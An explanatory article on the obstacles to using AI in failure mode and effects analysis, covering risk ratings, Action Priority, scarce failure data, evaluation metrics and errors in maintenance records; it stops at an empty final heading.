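# Obstacles to using AI in failure mode and effects analysis

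## What an FMEA is and where AI is used in it

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a product or process could fail, before the product ships or the process starts running. A team of engineers goes through the product part by part, or the process step by step, and writes down how each item could fail to do its job, what the effects would be, and what could cause the failure. The team then scores the risk and decides which failures to act on first. The resulting table can have hundreds of rows. A design FMEA (DFMEA) covers the product, and a process FMEA (PFMEA) covers the process that makes it.

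The US armed forces wrote the first FMEA procedure, MIL-P-1629, in 1949 and revised it in 1980 as MIL-STD-1629A. NASA's contractors used versions of it in the 1960s, and Ford brought it to car making in the 1970s. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a general standard, now numbered IEC 60812, in 1985, and the engineering society SAE published J1739 for the car industry in 1994. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in North America and the German industry association VDA had different manuals, so a parts supplier with customers using each had to prepare separate FMEAs, as Barsalou (2022) recounts in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. The two bodies merged their manuals into the AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook in June 2019. The car industry's quality standard, IATF 16949, makes FMEA mandatory for suppliers, as Komatina, Marinković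 and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing PFMEA Decision-Making*.

### One row of a design FMEA

One of the handbook's examples is the small electric motor that raises and lowers a car window. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025), a review from the University of Bradford and the parts supplier Valeo, reproduces an adapted version of one row from this example. The row spans three levels of the product. The middle level is the focus element, the part under analysis. In this row it is the commutation system, which switches the current from coil to coil as the motor turns.

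| Level | Element | Function | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next higher | Window-lifter motor | Converts electrical into mechanical energy | Effect: torque and speed of the motor too low (severity 6) |
| Focus element | Commutation system | Carries current between pairs of coils | Failure mode: an angle deviation intermittently connects the wrong coils |
| Next lower | Brush card body | Transmits forces between spring and motor body, to hold the brush springs in position | Cause: the body bends where the carbon brush touches it |

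Read from the bottom up, the row describes a causal chain. The plastic or metal body that holds the brushes bends, so the brushes sit at the wrong angle, current occasionally reaches the wrong coils, and the motor turns too slowly and too weakly.

The handbook prescribes seven steps: planning and preparation, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation, and documentation of the results. Function analysis comes before failure analysis because the failures are derived from the functions. Kornek and Bert (2024), in *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy*, followed the handbook's method in a hospital and derived each failure by negating a function. For example, one function is that the dosimetrist, who plans the radiation dose, selects the correct dose algorithm. Negating it gives a cause, which is that the dosimetrist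 selects the wrong algorithm. The plan then underestimates the dose to healthy organs (the failure mode), and the patient may suffer toxic side effects (the effect). Negating every function in every possible way would in principle yield every failure mode, but there would be far too many to use. Kornek and Bert gathered more than 1,400 failure modes from the literature and kept 75 high-risk chains. They left out errors of omission by assuming that staff carry out every step.

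Barsalou points out that the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on where in the causal chain one looks. In the row above, the bent brush card body is a cause. If the team that designs the brush card writes its own FMEA, one level down, the bending is the failure mode, the wrongly connected coils are its effect, and the cause must lie in some characteristic of the card, perhaps its thickness or material. One level up, in an FMEA of the complete window lifter, the weak motor would be the cause of a window that closes too slowly. This is awkward for software, because a technician's note that reads "brush card bent" has no correct label until someone sets the level of the analysis, and two engineers who label it differently may both be right.

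The layout of the worksheet has changed too. Ford's *DFMEA* (2008), preserved in a US regulator's file, is a steering-system analysis that Ford began in 1997 and revised in 2004. It has a single column for the item and its function, while the 2019 form has separate columns for three levels. A company that wants a model to learn from its archive will usually have tables of both kinds.

### Severity, occurrence, detection, and the number they make

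The fifth step, risk analysis, gives each chain three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity rates the effect. A 10 can mean danger to a person without warning, and a 1 can mean an effect that nobody notices. Occurrence rates how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection rates how hard it is to catch the cause or the failure mode in time, so a high rating is bad here too.

Severity is the only rating that is a fairly direct judgment about the world. The occurrence scale for design FMEAs, as reproduced in the training firm Omnex's *System FMEA / DFMEA / DVP&R* (2019), is based largely on novelty and experience. A 10 means the first use of a new technology that nobody has operated before, a 5 means detail changes in a proven design, and a 1 means the design has made the cause impossible. Omnex warns that the number ranks causes within one FMEA and may not match their actual likelihood. A model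 that predicts occurrence ratings from counts of past failures therefore predicts something slightly different from what the team wrote down.

The scales also differ between organisations and change over time, so a rating is hard for a person or a model to interpret without its scale and date. Kornek and Bert found that a cause that arises more than once a day rates 7 in the handbook but 9 or 10 in the joint recommendations of German radiation-medicine bodies. AIAG and VDA originally gave a detection rating of 7 to a proven test late in development, but their corrections of June 2020 gave it to a new, unproven test early enough to change the production tools. The Japanese Standards Association's bilingual errata sheet, *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), lists this change.

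For decades teams multiplied the three ratings into a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The risk priority number (RPN) runs from 1 to 1,000, and teams worked through the table from the highest number down until time or money ran out. The published window-lifter row has a severity rating of 6 but no occurrence or detection rating. If a team rated occurrence 4 and detection 5, the RPN would be 6 × 4 × 5 = 120.

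The RPN is weak because it treats the three ratings as interchangeable. A failure with severity 9, occurrence 2 and detection 5 has an RPN of 90. So does a failure with severity 3, occurrence 6 and detection 5, though the first is dangerous and the second a nuisance. The ratings are also ordinal, meaning that they put things in order without fixed distances between them. Multiplying them is therefore mathematically questionable, because it treats an 8 as twice as bad as a 4.

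In 2019, AIAG and VDA replaced the RPN with Action Priority (AP), a look-up table that assigns High, Medium or Low to each of the 1,000 possible combinations of severity, occurrence and detection ratings. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. An engineer finds the band for the severity rating, then the occurrence band within it, then the detection band within that. By Kornek and Bert's count, 318 combinations are High, 214 Medium and 468 Low. The table below shows pairs of combinations that have the same RPN but different AP priorities. The priorities for the first pair come from Omnex, and those for the second come from Barsalou.

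| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 | Medium |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 | Low |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |

If the AP rating is High, the team must improve the controls or justify in writing why the current ones are enough. If it is Medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is Low, the team may leave the controls as they are. AP ranks the need for action and is not meant to measure the risk itself.

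Engineers following the older practice knew about the problem. According to Quality Digest, any severity of 9 or 10 already called for attention, whatever the RPN. AIAG's 2008 manual rejected the use of an RPN threshold to decide when to act, and SAE International describes an update of J1739 that put less emphasis on thresholds. Some customers imposed them anyway. The 2021 edition of J1739 still lets teams use the RPN instead of AP.

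The practical effect of the change is less clear than the examples suggest. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and compared AP with a rule that requires action at an RPN of 100 or more. The number of actions stays the same if teams act on both High and Medium, and falls only if they act on High alone. Kornek and Bert set their RPN action levels at 110 and 27 in another simulation and got a larger difference, with 1.7 additional corrective actions per failure mode under AP and 3.6 under the RPN. Such comparisons depend a good deal on the thresholds chosen.

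They also depend on whose ratings are used. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, had nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres rate the same 63 failure modes, then combined the ratings in three ways. They applied AP to each combined set, along with a traditional rule that selects the top quarter of RPNs plus anything with a severity of 8 or more. With average ratings, AP selected 8 failure modes and the traditional rule 24. With the lowest occurrence rating, the highest severity rating and the average detection rating, AP selected 7 and the traditional rule 30, including all 7. With the worst rating on every scale, AP selected 38 and the traditional rule 30. The physicists never reached full consensus, and they disagreed most about detection. A developer's report that a model's ratings match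 the experts' is therefore more useful if it also includes how closely the experts agreed with each other.

### Three uses of AI

An FMEA is slow to produce because it needs people from several departments, much of its content comes from brainstorming, and the finished table is free text that someone has to revise whenever the design changes. Younus and colleagues note that companies therefore often treat the FMEA as a one-off compliance document. The AI methods in their review are meant to take over different parts of this work and fall into three groups.

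The oldest group predicts failures or ratings from records. A developer trains a model on past cases with known outcomes, then uses it to predict the outcomes of new cases. Younus and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Sader and colleagues, who used 1,532 recorded failures to train four models that classify failures and predict the ratings behind the RPN. The models' precision and recall were between 86.6% and 93.2%. Other work in this group uses FMEA vocabulary but is less relevant to filling in an FMEA table. Feng and colleagues (2020) reached 96% accuracy in classifying how reinforced concrete columns fail, on 254 test samples, but their model sorts columns into failure modes that people had already defined and cannot identify new ones.

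A second group extracts facts about failures from text. Repair shops and plants keep large numbers of work orders, each of which records one maintenance job in a few coded fields and a short note. A note such as "seal lkg, replaced" contains an item, a failure mode and an action, and a language-processing model can learn to label each of them. Analysts can then use thousands of labeled notes to find which failure modes occur and how often, which informs both the failure analysis and the occurrence ratings. Younus and colleagues cite de Aguiar and colleagues (2024), who looked for recurring patterns in 1,312 maintenance records of blowout preventers, the safety valves on oil wells. Damaged seals were one of the common problems they found, though experts still had to resolve the ambiguous cases.

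The third and newest group drafts the table itself. An engineer describes the product to a large language model (LLM) and asks for the product's functions, failure modes, effects, causes and sometimes ratings. An LLM is a model trained on very large amounts of text to process and generate language. In early tests, the failure modes were more usable than the ratings.

These uses enter the procedure at different points and go wrong in different ways. A prediction model is limited by the quality of the past cases it is built on. An extraction model can misread a note, but an engineer can check its output against the original. An LLM can write a fluent row about a failure that has never happened and never will, or about a real one that no record mentions, and the engineer can't tell which from the wording.

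### Reading the scores

Most of these studies report precision, recall or F1. To see what these measure, suppose an engineer has established that five of a company's ten work orders report a leaking seal. A model flags four of the ten as seal leaks. Three are right and one is wrong, and the model has missed two real leaks.

- Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right: 3 of 4, or 0.75.
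- Recall is the share of the right answers that the model finds: 3 of 5, or 0.60.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. It stays low if either of them is low.

Many of the studies instead report accuracy, the share of all ten decisions that are right. Here it is 7 of 10, because the model also correctly left four work orders alone. Accuracy can be very misleading when failures are rare. If only one of the ten work orders reported a leak, a model that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate with a recall of zero. A 96% accuracy therefore can't be compared directly with an F1 score of 0.89, and nobody can tell which model is better without knowing the mix of cases behind the two scores.

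An engineer who sees a wrong row in an FMEA can delete it, which takes some time and patience, but a missing row is harder to notice. Recall therefore deserves particular attention in anything that proposes failure modes. It is also harder to measure than precision, because it requires a complete list of the right answers, and no such list exists for a new product.

Many published tests used models that their makers have since replaced. El Hassani and colleagues, whose 2025 framework Younus and colleagues describe, worked with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so a paper can be several years newer than the model it covers. Each result therefore needs to be read with the model's name and date, and a poor score for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence of how a current model would perform. Scores for small models trained on one company's records probably stay relevant for longer,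 because they depend so heavily on those records.

### Five obstacles

After going through all three uses, Younus and colleagues list five obstacles:

1. Failure data are often too few or too noisy, particularly for systems at an early stage, and this limits how well a model performs and how far its results generalise.
2. Language-processing models often do poorly on specialist terminology unless they get additional training or domain knowledge.
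3. Complex models may predict accurately and still look like black boxes, which makes engineers reluctant to rely on them in high-stakes decisions.
4. Developers must often re-engineer a model for each industrial setting, so that a tool built for one system rarely works as it stands on another.
5. Building AI tools into existing FMEA work takes considerable expertise, computing infrastructure and an organisation that is ready for them.

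## Judging whether there is enough failure data

The first of the five obstacles, too few failure data, affects some parts of an FMEA far more than others. A team can put "seal leaks" in the table without any records if a member knows pumps. Justifying an occurrence rating of 3 for that row may take the history of thousands of pumps. A developer who wants to predict which pumps will leak needs many recorded leaks to train the model and others, kept out of the training, to test it. A plant can have 50,000 work orders and still have too few leaks for this, because most work orders concern minor faults.

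### Why the important failures are missing

Younus and colleagues note that identifying failure modes, causes and effects is speculative for a new design, which has no failure history. This is a problem because a design FMEA is most useful before the design is fixed. Published guidance helps only a little. *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (Lin, Patel and Constantinides, 2025), an IBM paper on small language models for monitoring equipment, relies on ISO guidance that covers only ten kinds of asset, including pumps, compressors and power transformers.

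Maintenance limits how many failures appear in the records of established equipment. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) explains that letting a machine run until it breaks makes sense mainly for non-critical equipment. Where a breakdown would be dangerous or expensive, operators replace parts early, and according to *Risk or Replace* (2026) they often replace parts that still work. As a result, training data may contain few or no examples of failure, and some types of fault may never have been recorded, according to Miller and Dubrawski's *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020).

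If an operator replaces a pump seal after 5,000 hours and the old seal is still sound, the record shows that the seal would have lasted more than 5,000 hours, but not how much more. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Coding the replacement as a failure trains the model to predict that seals fail at 5,000 hours, while dropping the record discards the evidence that the seal survived that long. Survival models can use censored records properly, but they still need some real failures to estimate when seals fail.

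Maintenance engineers call the general problem the Resnikoff conundrum, after Howard Resnikoff, a mathematician who wrote about reliability-centred maintenance in 1978. Reliability-centred maintenance is a procedure for deciding which maintenance each item needs, and it takes most of its inputs from an FMEA. *Aerospace Predictive Maintenance* (SAE International, 2020) gives the argument as the maintenance writer John Moubray retold it. Failures with worse consequences are rarer, and testing equipment until it fails is unethical where safety is at stake and usually too expensive anyway. There may therefore be no statistically useful data on the failures that matter most. Moubray concluded that actuarial analysis was impractical in these cases and that engineers should question experienced operators and maintainers instead.

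Better maintenance worsens the conundrum because it prevents the critical failures from which a model could have learned. If a company has ample data on such failures, preventing them is more urgent than working on its model.

Preventive maintenance also limits what a model's predictions mean. A model trained on pumps whose seals were changed every 5,000 hours estimates how often such pumps fail on that schedule. If engineers see a low predicted rate and extend the interval to 10,000 hours, the prediction no longer applies. An occurrence rating also depends on maintenance, because the team assigns it with the current preventive measures in mind. A failure dataset therefore needs accompanying maintenance records.

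Some machines fail often enough to give a developer plenty of data to work with. *Reliability-centered maintenance* (2017) covers two sugarcane harvesters over thirty months, from January 2015 to August 2017. They stopped 1,347 times, and 1,161 of the stops were corrective, about 19 per machine each month. But a stopped harvester mostly loses its owner money and time, so the owner can tolerate stoppages that an airline can't. Failure data tend to be plentiful for low severity ratings and scarce for high ones, so a model's average score over a whole archive is a poor measure of how well it handles failures with a severity of 9 or 10.

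The records can also describe a failure's effect on the system without identifying the component that caused it. Miller and Dubrawski give the example of an engine that fails to start because a valve gasket has ruptured. The log may record the failed start but not the ruptured gasket. Even a thousand such entries would not give the gasket an occurrence rating in an FMEA.

Other companies' records could fill some of these gaps, but few companies publish them. Outsiders can read Ford's steering FMEA because it ended up in a regulator's file. For aircraft, *Data Strategies for Fleetwide Predictive Maintenance* (2018) names two main public reference datasets, one on bearing faults from the University of Cincinnati and one on turbofan engine failures from NASA. Neither covers the complicated parts-replacement schedules that any real fleet has. According to *Aerospace Predictive Maintenance*, companies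 are reluctant to share operating data because the data reveal how they use their machines, which is intellectual property, and because they are increasingly aware that the data are worth money. Manufacturers, operators and repair shops also hold separate parts of the same machine's history in incompatible formats.

### What a record without failures can show

If a plant runs 20 pumps for five years without a seal failure, it has 100 pump-years of data and an observed failure rate of zero. A script that converts failure counts into occurrence ratings would assign the lowest rating, which would be far too optimistic. It is more useful to estimate how high the true failure rate could be with a record of no failures still reasonably likely.

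If failures arise independently and at a constant rate of λ per pump-year, the number of failures in T pump-years follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

For k = 0 this reduces to e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

The rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/T, where T is the number of pump-years without a failure. With T = 100, the bound is 0.03 failures per pump-year. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one plant in twenty would get through 100 pump-years without a failure. To bring the bound down to 0.001, the plant would need about 3,000 pump-years without a failure, such as 300 pumps for ten years.

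Suppose a company uses a purely numerical occurrence scale. The minimum rate, in occurrences per pump-year, is 0.1 for a score of 10, 0.05 for a 9, 0.02 for an 8, 0.01 for a 7, 0.002 for a 6, 0.0005 for a 5, 0.0001 for a 4 and 0.00001 for a 3. Rarer causes get a 2, except those that the design has made impossible, which get a 1.

| Pump-years without a failure | 95% upper bound per pump-year | Occurrence ratings still possible |
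|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 1 to 10 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 1 to 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 1 to 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.0010 | 1 to 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.00030 | 1 to 4 |
| 100,000 | 0.000030 | 1 to 3 |

A century of trouble-free pumping therefore rules out only two of the ten occurrence ratings. If the row has a severity of 6 and a detection rating of 5, its risk priority number could be 60 (with an occurrence of 2) or 240 (with an occurrence of 8), and the team can't tell which is right from the plant's own data. Teams do give such parts low occurrence ratings, and they may well be right, but they base those ratings on engineering knowledge and experience elsewhere.

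A few failures still leave the rate uncertain. One failure in 100 pump-years raises the upper bound to 0.047, and two raise it to 0.063. With ten failures, the estimated rate is 0.10, but the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.048 to 0.18 and still overlaps three ratings on this scale.

The bound also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that every failure is recorded. Three thousand new pumps running for one year give the same 3,000 pump-years as 300 running for ten, but a seal that wears out in its eighth year will not fail in the first group. A constant rate is often roughly right for complex electronics, but not for parts that wear, such as seals, bearings and brushes. If maintenance staff record only half of all seal failures, the chance of an empty log rises to e^(−λT/2), and the bound for 100 pump-years doubles to 0.06.

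### Why rare failures make a model look good

Suppose 10 of 1,000 parts will fail. A model that never predicts a failure is 99% accurate. A second model finds nine of the ten failures, a recall of 90%, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound parts. That is 49.5 false alarms on average, so its precision is 9 / (9 + 49.5), or about 15%. Its accuracy is about 95%, lower than the first model's.

Precision is low mostly because the failures are rare. The next table keeps the second model's 90% recall and 5% false alarm rate, and changes only the number of parts that fail.

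| Failing parts per 1,000 | Failures found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

Many models learn poorly from very rare cases, so developers often balance their training data, using equal numbers of failed and sound parts. This is reasonable, but if they also balance the test data, they will measure the precision in the first row, while the plant that installs the model will get something like the precision in the third or fourth row. An engineer can check for this by asking what share of the test cases were failures and comparing it with the share in the plant.

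*Aerospace Predictive Maintenance* recommends the confusion matrix and the receiver operating characteristic curve for weighing missed failures against false alarms. The confusion matrix is a table of right and wrong answers by type. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at different settings of the model. It can mislead here because recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in all four rows above. A model can have an excellent curve even if most of the inspections it prompts are of sound parts.

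At 15% precision, maintainers inspect nearly seven parts for every failure they catch. That may be worthwhile if an inspection takes five minutes and the failure would stop a refinery. It is unworkable if each alarm takes an aircraft out of service, and the book warns that a few such false alarms can quickly destroy trust that takes a long time to rebuild.

Having few failures also makes the model's test results unreliable. If a model finds nine of ten failures, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. If the whole dataset has only ten failures and the developer holds out a fifth of it for testing, the test set contains two failures, and the measured recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. To show with 95% confidence that a model finds more than 99% of failures, the developer needs a test set with about 300 failures, and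 the model must find all of them. A company would redesign a critical part long before it had seen that many failures.

### Two published successes

*Enhancing Failure Mode and Effects Analysis Using Auto Machine Learning* (Sader, Husti and Daróczi, 2020), which Younus and colleagues describe, is a useful case because it deals directly with the FMEA ratings. The researchers used software that automatically selects and tunes a model. Their data consisted of 1,532 failures recorded over one year, each with a description and its ratings. According to Sader's doctoral thesis, the industrial partner was CLAAS Hungária, a maker of agricultural machinery.

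The paper's own abstract gives this range for precision only, although Younus and colleagues give it for both precision and recall. Average recall was between 67.9% and 87.9%, so the weakest model missed about a third of the right answers.

Sader and colleagues held out 10% of the dataset, or about 153 failures, for testing. That is a fair number overall but small for any single rating. If only five of the test cases have a severity of 9, one mistake changes the recall for that rating by 20 percentage points. The chance of an error also grows when all three ratings must be right. If a model for each rating were right 88% of the time, and the errors were independent, all three ratings would be right for only 68% of failures.

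What the models learned to predict matters more than the size of the test. They were trained on the ratings in the company's registry, and severity and detection ratings are human judgments. A high score therefore means that a model reproduces the judgments of this company's raters, including any habits they share. Experts disagree among themselves, as the physicists in the study by Rangel and colleagues did, so how closely a model matches one set of ratings does not prove whether it is accurate. If the raters based the occurrence rating on how often the same failure appeared in the registry, the model has only learned to reproduce a count that could be done in a spreadsheet.

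All 1,532 cases were also failures that had already happened, probably mostly to machines of the same few types. A random tenth of one year's reports is likely to include failures very similar to those in the other nine tenths. Testing on that tenth is a good way to check whether the models can rate next week's failure reports consistently, and the results suggest that they could save the company some work. It does not show how the models would rate failures in a new type of harvester. To test that, the developer would hold out an entire machine type, or at least train on the earlier months and test on the later ones. A second team would also rate the test cases independently.

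Naranjo and colleagues (2025) report a still more impressive figure, 98.18% accuracy on electric-vehicle faults, but how impressive it is depends on the mix of cases. It would be excellent if half the test cases were faults, but if only 2% were, a model that never reported a fault would do about as well. The number of cases matters too. A model that gets 54 of 55 cases right scores 98.18%, the same as one that gets 5,400 of 5,500 right, but with only 55 cases its true accuracy could easily be near 90%. An engineer considering such a model for an FMEA should also check whether data from the same vehicle appear in both the training and test sets, since the model could then succeed by recognising the vehicle. Labels are also more reliable if a mechanic confirmed them by taking the part out than if an engineer assigned them by looking at the same signals as the model.

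### Borrowing data, and what each kind of borrowing assumes

Pooling data across plants is the most direct remedy. If thirty plants each have 100 pump-years without a failure, pooling lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.03 to 0.001 per pump-year. Oil and gas companies have pooled equipment failure data for decades in the OREDA database, and *Data Strategies for Fleetwide Predictive Maintenance* describes wider sharing as the clearest path to better methods. But the calculation assumes that the pumps are interchangeable. Miller and Dubrawski explain that long-lived machines often aren't, because each has its own history of repairs, modifications and use, and a new supplier's replacement parts may have slightly different tolerances. If 29 plants pump clean water and the thirtieth pumps slurry, the joint bound describes an average pump and is of little use to the thirtieth plant.

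A Bayesian prior is a more flexible way to use data from similar equipment. The engineer starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate, based on similar parts, and updates it with the new part's own record. Suppose similar pumps had two failures in 500 pump-years. A gamma distribution can represent this as "2 failures, 500 pump-years", and the engineer updates it by adding the new pump's failures and pump-years. After 100 pump-years without a failure, it becomes "2 failures, 600 pump-years". The mean rate is 2/600, or 0.0033 failures per pump-year, and there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.0079. On the illustrative scale, the highest plausible occurrence rating drops from 8 to 6.

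Five sixths of that evidence comes from the old pumps. If the new pump has a different seal with a true failure rate of 0.02, it will still run for 100 pump-years without a failure about one time in seven. The team would then rate the failure at most a 6 where the scale calls for an 8, and would have nothing in the record to show the mistake. Engineers can give the old evidence less weight, for example by counting it as 1 failure in 250 pump-years, but here this only raises the bound from 0.0079 to 0.0086, and it doesn't make the old pumps a valid comparison. A team that uses a prior should therefore write down which parts it came from and which design changes might make it irrelevant.

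Transfer learning applies a similar idea to a predictive model. The developer trains the model on a failure with many examples and adapts it to one with few. Li and colleagues (2022) tried transfer between failure types, and Miller and Dubrawski suggest it for fleets of similar but not identical machines. Transfer depends on the two failures having something in common that shows up in the data. Two kinds of bearing damage may both change the vibration, but a bearing that wears and a control board that fails suddenly have little in common. The developer also needs some examples of the rare failure to check whether the transfer worked, so the method reduces the number of failures needed for training but does little to reduce the number needed for testing.

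The condition of parts that never failed can also be informative. *Aerospace Predictive Maintenance* argues that Moubray's conclusion is out of date, partly because of Bayesian methods, machine learning and detailed simulations of individual machines. Its most convincing suggestion is to inspect used parts closely or run them to failure after removal. If a seal removed at 5,000 hours has lost a third of its thickness, that loss is a measurement of wear, and fifty such seals give a rate of wear even if none has leaked. The book also describes age exploration, an element of reliability-centred maintenance since a founding report of 1978, in which engineers systematically compare the condition of parts with their age and revise the maintenance tasks accordingly. *Risk or Replace* notes that degradation data were traditionally available only during downtime, but that monitoring now often supplies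 them in real time.

Wear measurements work for failures that develop gradually toward a known end point, but not for a connector that fails suddenly. When fault records are missing altogether, the main approach that Miller and Dubrawski found in the literature is anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it. This assumes that the equipment was operating normally when the training data was collected. Someone must also still work out which failure mode, if any, an anomaly such as unusual vibration indicates.

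Synthetic data are the easiest kind to obtain and to overrate. Lin and colleagues had large language models write multiple-choice questions about which failures affect an asset and which sensors can detect them. The only source documents they needed were lists of 54 assets, 66 sensors and 59 failure modes taken from ISO standards. Three models (Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4) voted on each answer. If only two agreed, the question kept its label only if both gave confidence scores above 90. This process produced about 6,000 questions with worked reasoning for each of three prompting styles. Small models trained on these questions improved by 11% to 23%, depending on the model, on a separate benchmark drawn from ISO standards.

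To check the facts, Lin and colleagues sampled 700 of the generated examples and found that a trusted source such as Wikipedia supported 70.8% of the individual claims in them. The benchmark itself scored 69.8% on the same measure, so much of the shortfall may reflect gaps in the trusted source. The vote can also fail, because three models trained on much the same text can share a mistake. Even if every generated fact were right, the questions would contain no new observation of a machine, so they can teach a small model that worn bearings tend to vibrate but not how many bearings wear out in a year.

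Meunier-Pion and colleagues (2025) use customer reviews, which are plentiful and record real observations, as a substitute for failure records. For consumer products, reviews could reveal failure effects that the design team never considered. Causes will be scarcer, because a reviewer usually knows that the vacuum cleaner stopped but rarely knows why. Reviews also don't show how common a failure is. If 40 people complain about a cracked handle, the team doesn't know how many handles are in use, how long they have been used, or how many owners of cracked handles said nothing. The complaints are good evidence that cracked handles belong in the FMEA table, but they are poor evidence for the occurrence rating.

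### What a team can do without failure data

Listing failure modes depends much less on records. Engineers know that seals leak, bearings seize and connectors corrode, and they can derive other failures, even for a part they have never seen in service, by negating each of its functions. Language models have some of this general knowledge too. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Mistral Large answered 320 of 500 benchmark questions correctly with worked examples in the prompt, and Llama 3.1 70B answered 303 with five examples chosen by experts. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. Even this accuracy is useful for a first list that engineers will check line by line, but it would be unacceptable for choosing the sensors on a turbine. Past FMEAs of similar products can provide more candidates.

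General knowledge is weakest on failures that arise between parts. Miller and Dubrawski mention systems in which no single component fails outright, but several worn ones no longer work together. Younus and colleagues find that conventional FMEA often misses unexpected interactions, even for mature products. A language model asked about each component separately will also often miss them, so both the prompt and the FMEA meeting have to include the interfaces between components.

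Scarce failure data affects the occurrence rating most. A team can often judge severity from physics and the product's purpose. For example, people may die if the brakes fail, however rarely that happens. *Aerospace Predictive Maintenance* advises engineers to give the likelihood estimate less influence when a failure would be extremely serious and extremely rare, because likelihood is much harder to estimate than impact. It then advises them to protect against that failure specifically, such as by monitoring for it. Action Priority also gives severity more weight than occurrence.

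The occurrence rating still needs a number, and the analyst should record the evidence beside it. "4, by analogy with the previous pump; no failures in 100 pump-years" is more useful than a bare 4. The next engineer can then see that the plant's own record is also consistent with an 8, and a developer won't later train a model on the 4 as if somebody had measured it.

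## Finding and correcting errors in maintenance records

A plant can have thousands of failures but record almost none of them. *Best Practices Framework for Improving Maintenance Data Quality to Enable Asset Performance Analytics* (Lukens, Naik and colleagues, 2019) gives an anonymised, illustrative example of a company with 1,800 pumps at three sites. The company's maintenance software held records of about 8,000 pump repairs, but staff had marked only two of them as failures. Dividing the pumps' total operating time by those two failures gave a mean time between failures of 48,282 months, or about 4,000 years. In the same records, each pump had a repair about once a year on average and an emergency repair about every three years.

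The figure of 4,000 years is obviously wrong. But if staff had marked half of the failures, it would have looked believable, and the occurrence rating in the company's FMEA could easily have been too low.

### How the errors get in

Technicians often write up jobs under time pressure, some time after finishing them. Sexton, Hodkiewicz and Brundage (2019), in *Categorization Errors for Data Entry in Maintenance Work-Orders*, broke the write-up into steps. The technician recalls the symptoms, works out their cause, and then searches the software's menus for matching codes. Users complain that the menus are so long they would rather pick "miscellaneous" and type an explanation. The cause field is especially easy to leave empty, because a technician can see that a seal leaks but may have to take the pump apart to learn why. If the job is to get the pump running, the technician can replace the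 seal without finding the cause, and the record then provides no evidence for the cause column of the FMEA.

Technicians enter the wrong code when the right one isn't on the menu, when they give up looking for it, or when the diagnosis was wrong. Each wrong code distorts the occurrence ratings of two failure modes, since one loses a case and the other gains it. Sexton and colleagues took a base probability for each kind of error from CREAM, an older method of estimating human error. A faulty diagnosis has a probability of 0.2, a missing code 0.03, and choosing the wrong code from the menu 0.0005. These are generic expert estimates, and CREAM's inventor considers the method obsolete, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers. It suggests that many errors arise before the technician opens the menu. Software that compares the code with the technician's note can't correct these errors, because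 the note contains the same wrong diagnosis.

Technicians also record some repairs as preventive work. Suppose a technician on a scheduled inspection finds a cracked hose, replaces it, and books the time to the inspection order to avoid opening a second one. The FMEA team's occurrence count is then one failure short, and the team loses evidence that this inspection catches cracked hoses, which should have lowered the detection rating.

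Counting work orders can also overstate failures. A burst seal may lead to one order for a temporary fix at night, another for the permanent repair when the part arrives, and a third for the electrician, so one failure is counted as three. Repeat failures are undercounted when nobody connects the orders. If one technician books the job to the pump and the next books it to the whole pumping station, a search for the pump finds only the first. A seal that fails three times in six months may mean the shaft is misaligned, but if the orders aren't connected, the FMEA wrongly lists wear as the cause, and the team may think that replacing the seal solved the problem.

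Even careful staff produce inconsistent records if they have no agreed definition of failure. *Where Is My Data For Making Reliability Improvements?* (Barringer and Weber, 1995) describes a chemical plant with about 4,000 pumps, where seal failures rose from 1,003 in 1989 to 1,689 in 1990 when emission monitoring began. The mean time between failures fell from 2.45 to 1.46 years. Barringer and Weber attribute such drops to a stricter criterion for failure, under which small leaks count. A model trained on both years would show a sudden, large drop in seal reliability, unless its developer knew about the new criterion.

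Barringer and Weber also show that a few missing words can change a failure analysis. One pump's history contains eight entries reading "seal burned up". Fuller descriptions show that three of the seals had heavy wear tracks, three had run without fluid, and two had run with too little flow. Engineers often fit a Weibull distribution to failure times. Its shape parameter is below 1 if the failure rate falls with age and above 1 if it rises. Treating all eight entries alike gave a shape parameter of 0.87, which suggests faulty new seals. Counting only the worn seals as failures and treating the other five as censored gave 2.03, which suggests wear, and raised the mean life from 694 to 1,146 days. An FMEA based on the short entries could recommend a better seal, when most of the problem was how people operated the pump.

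### A worked example of label error

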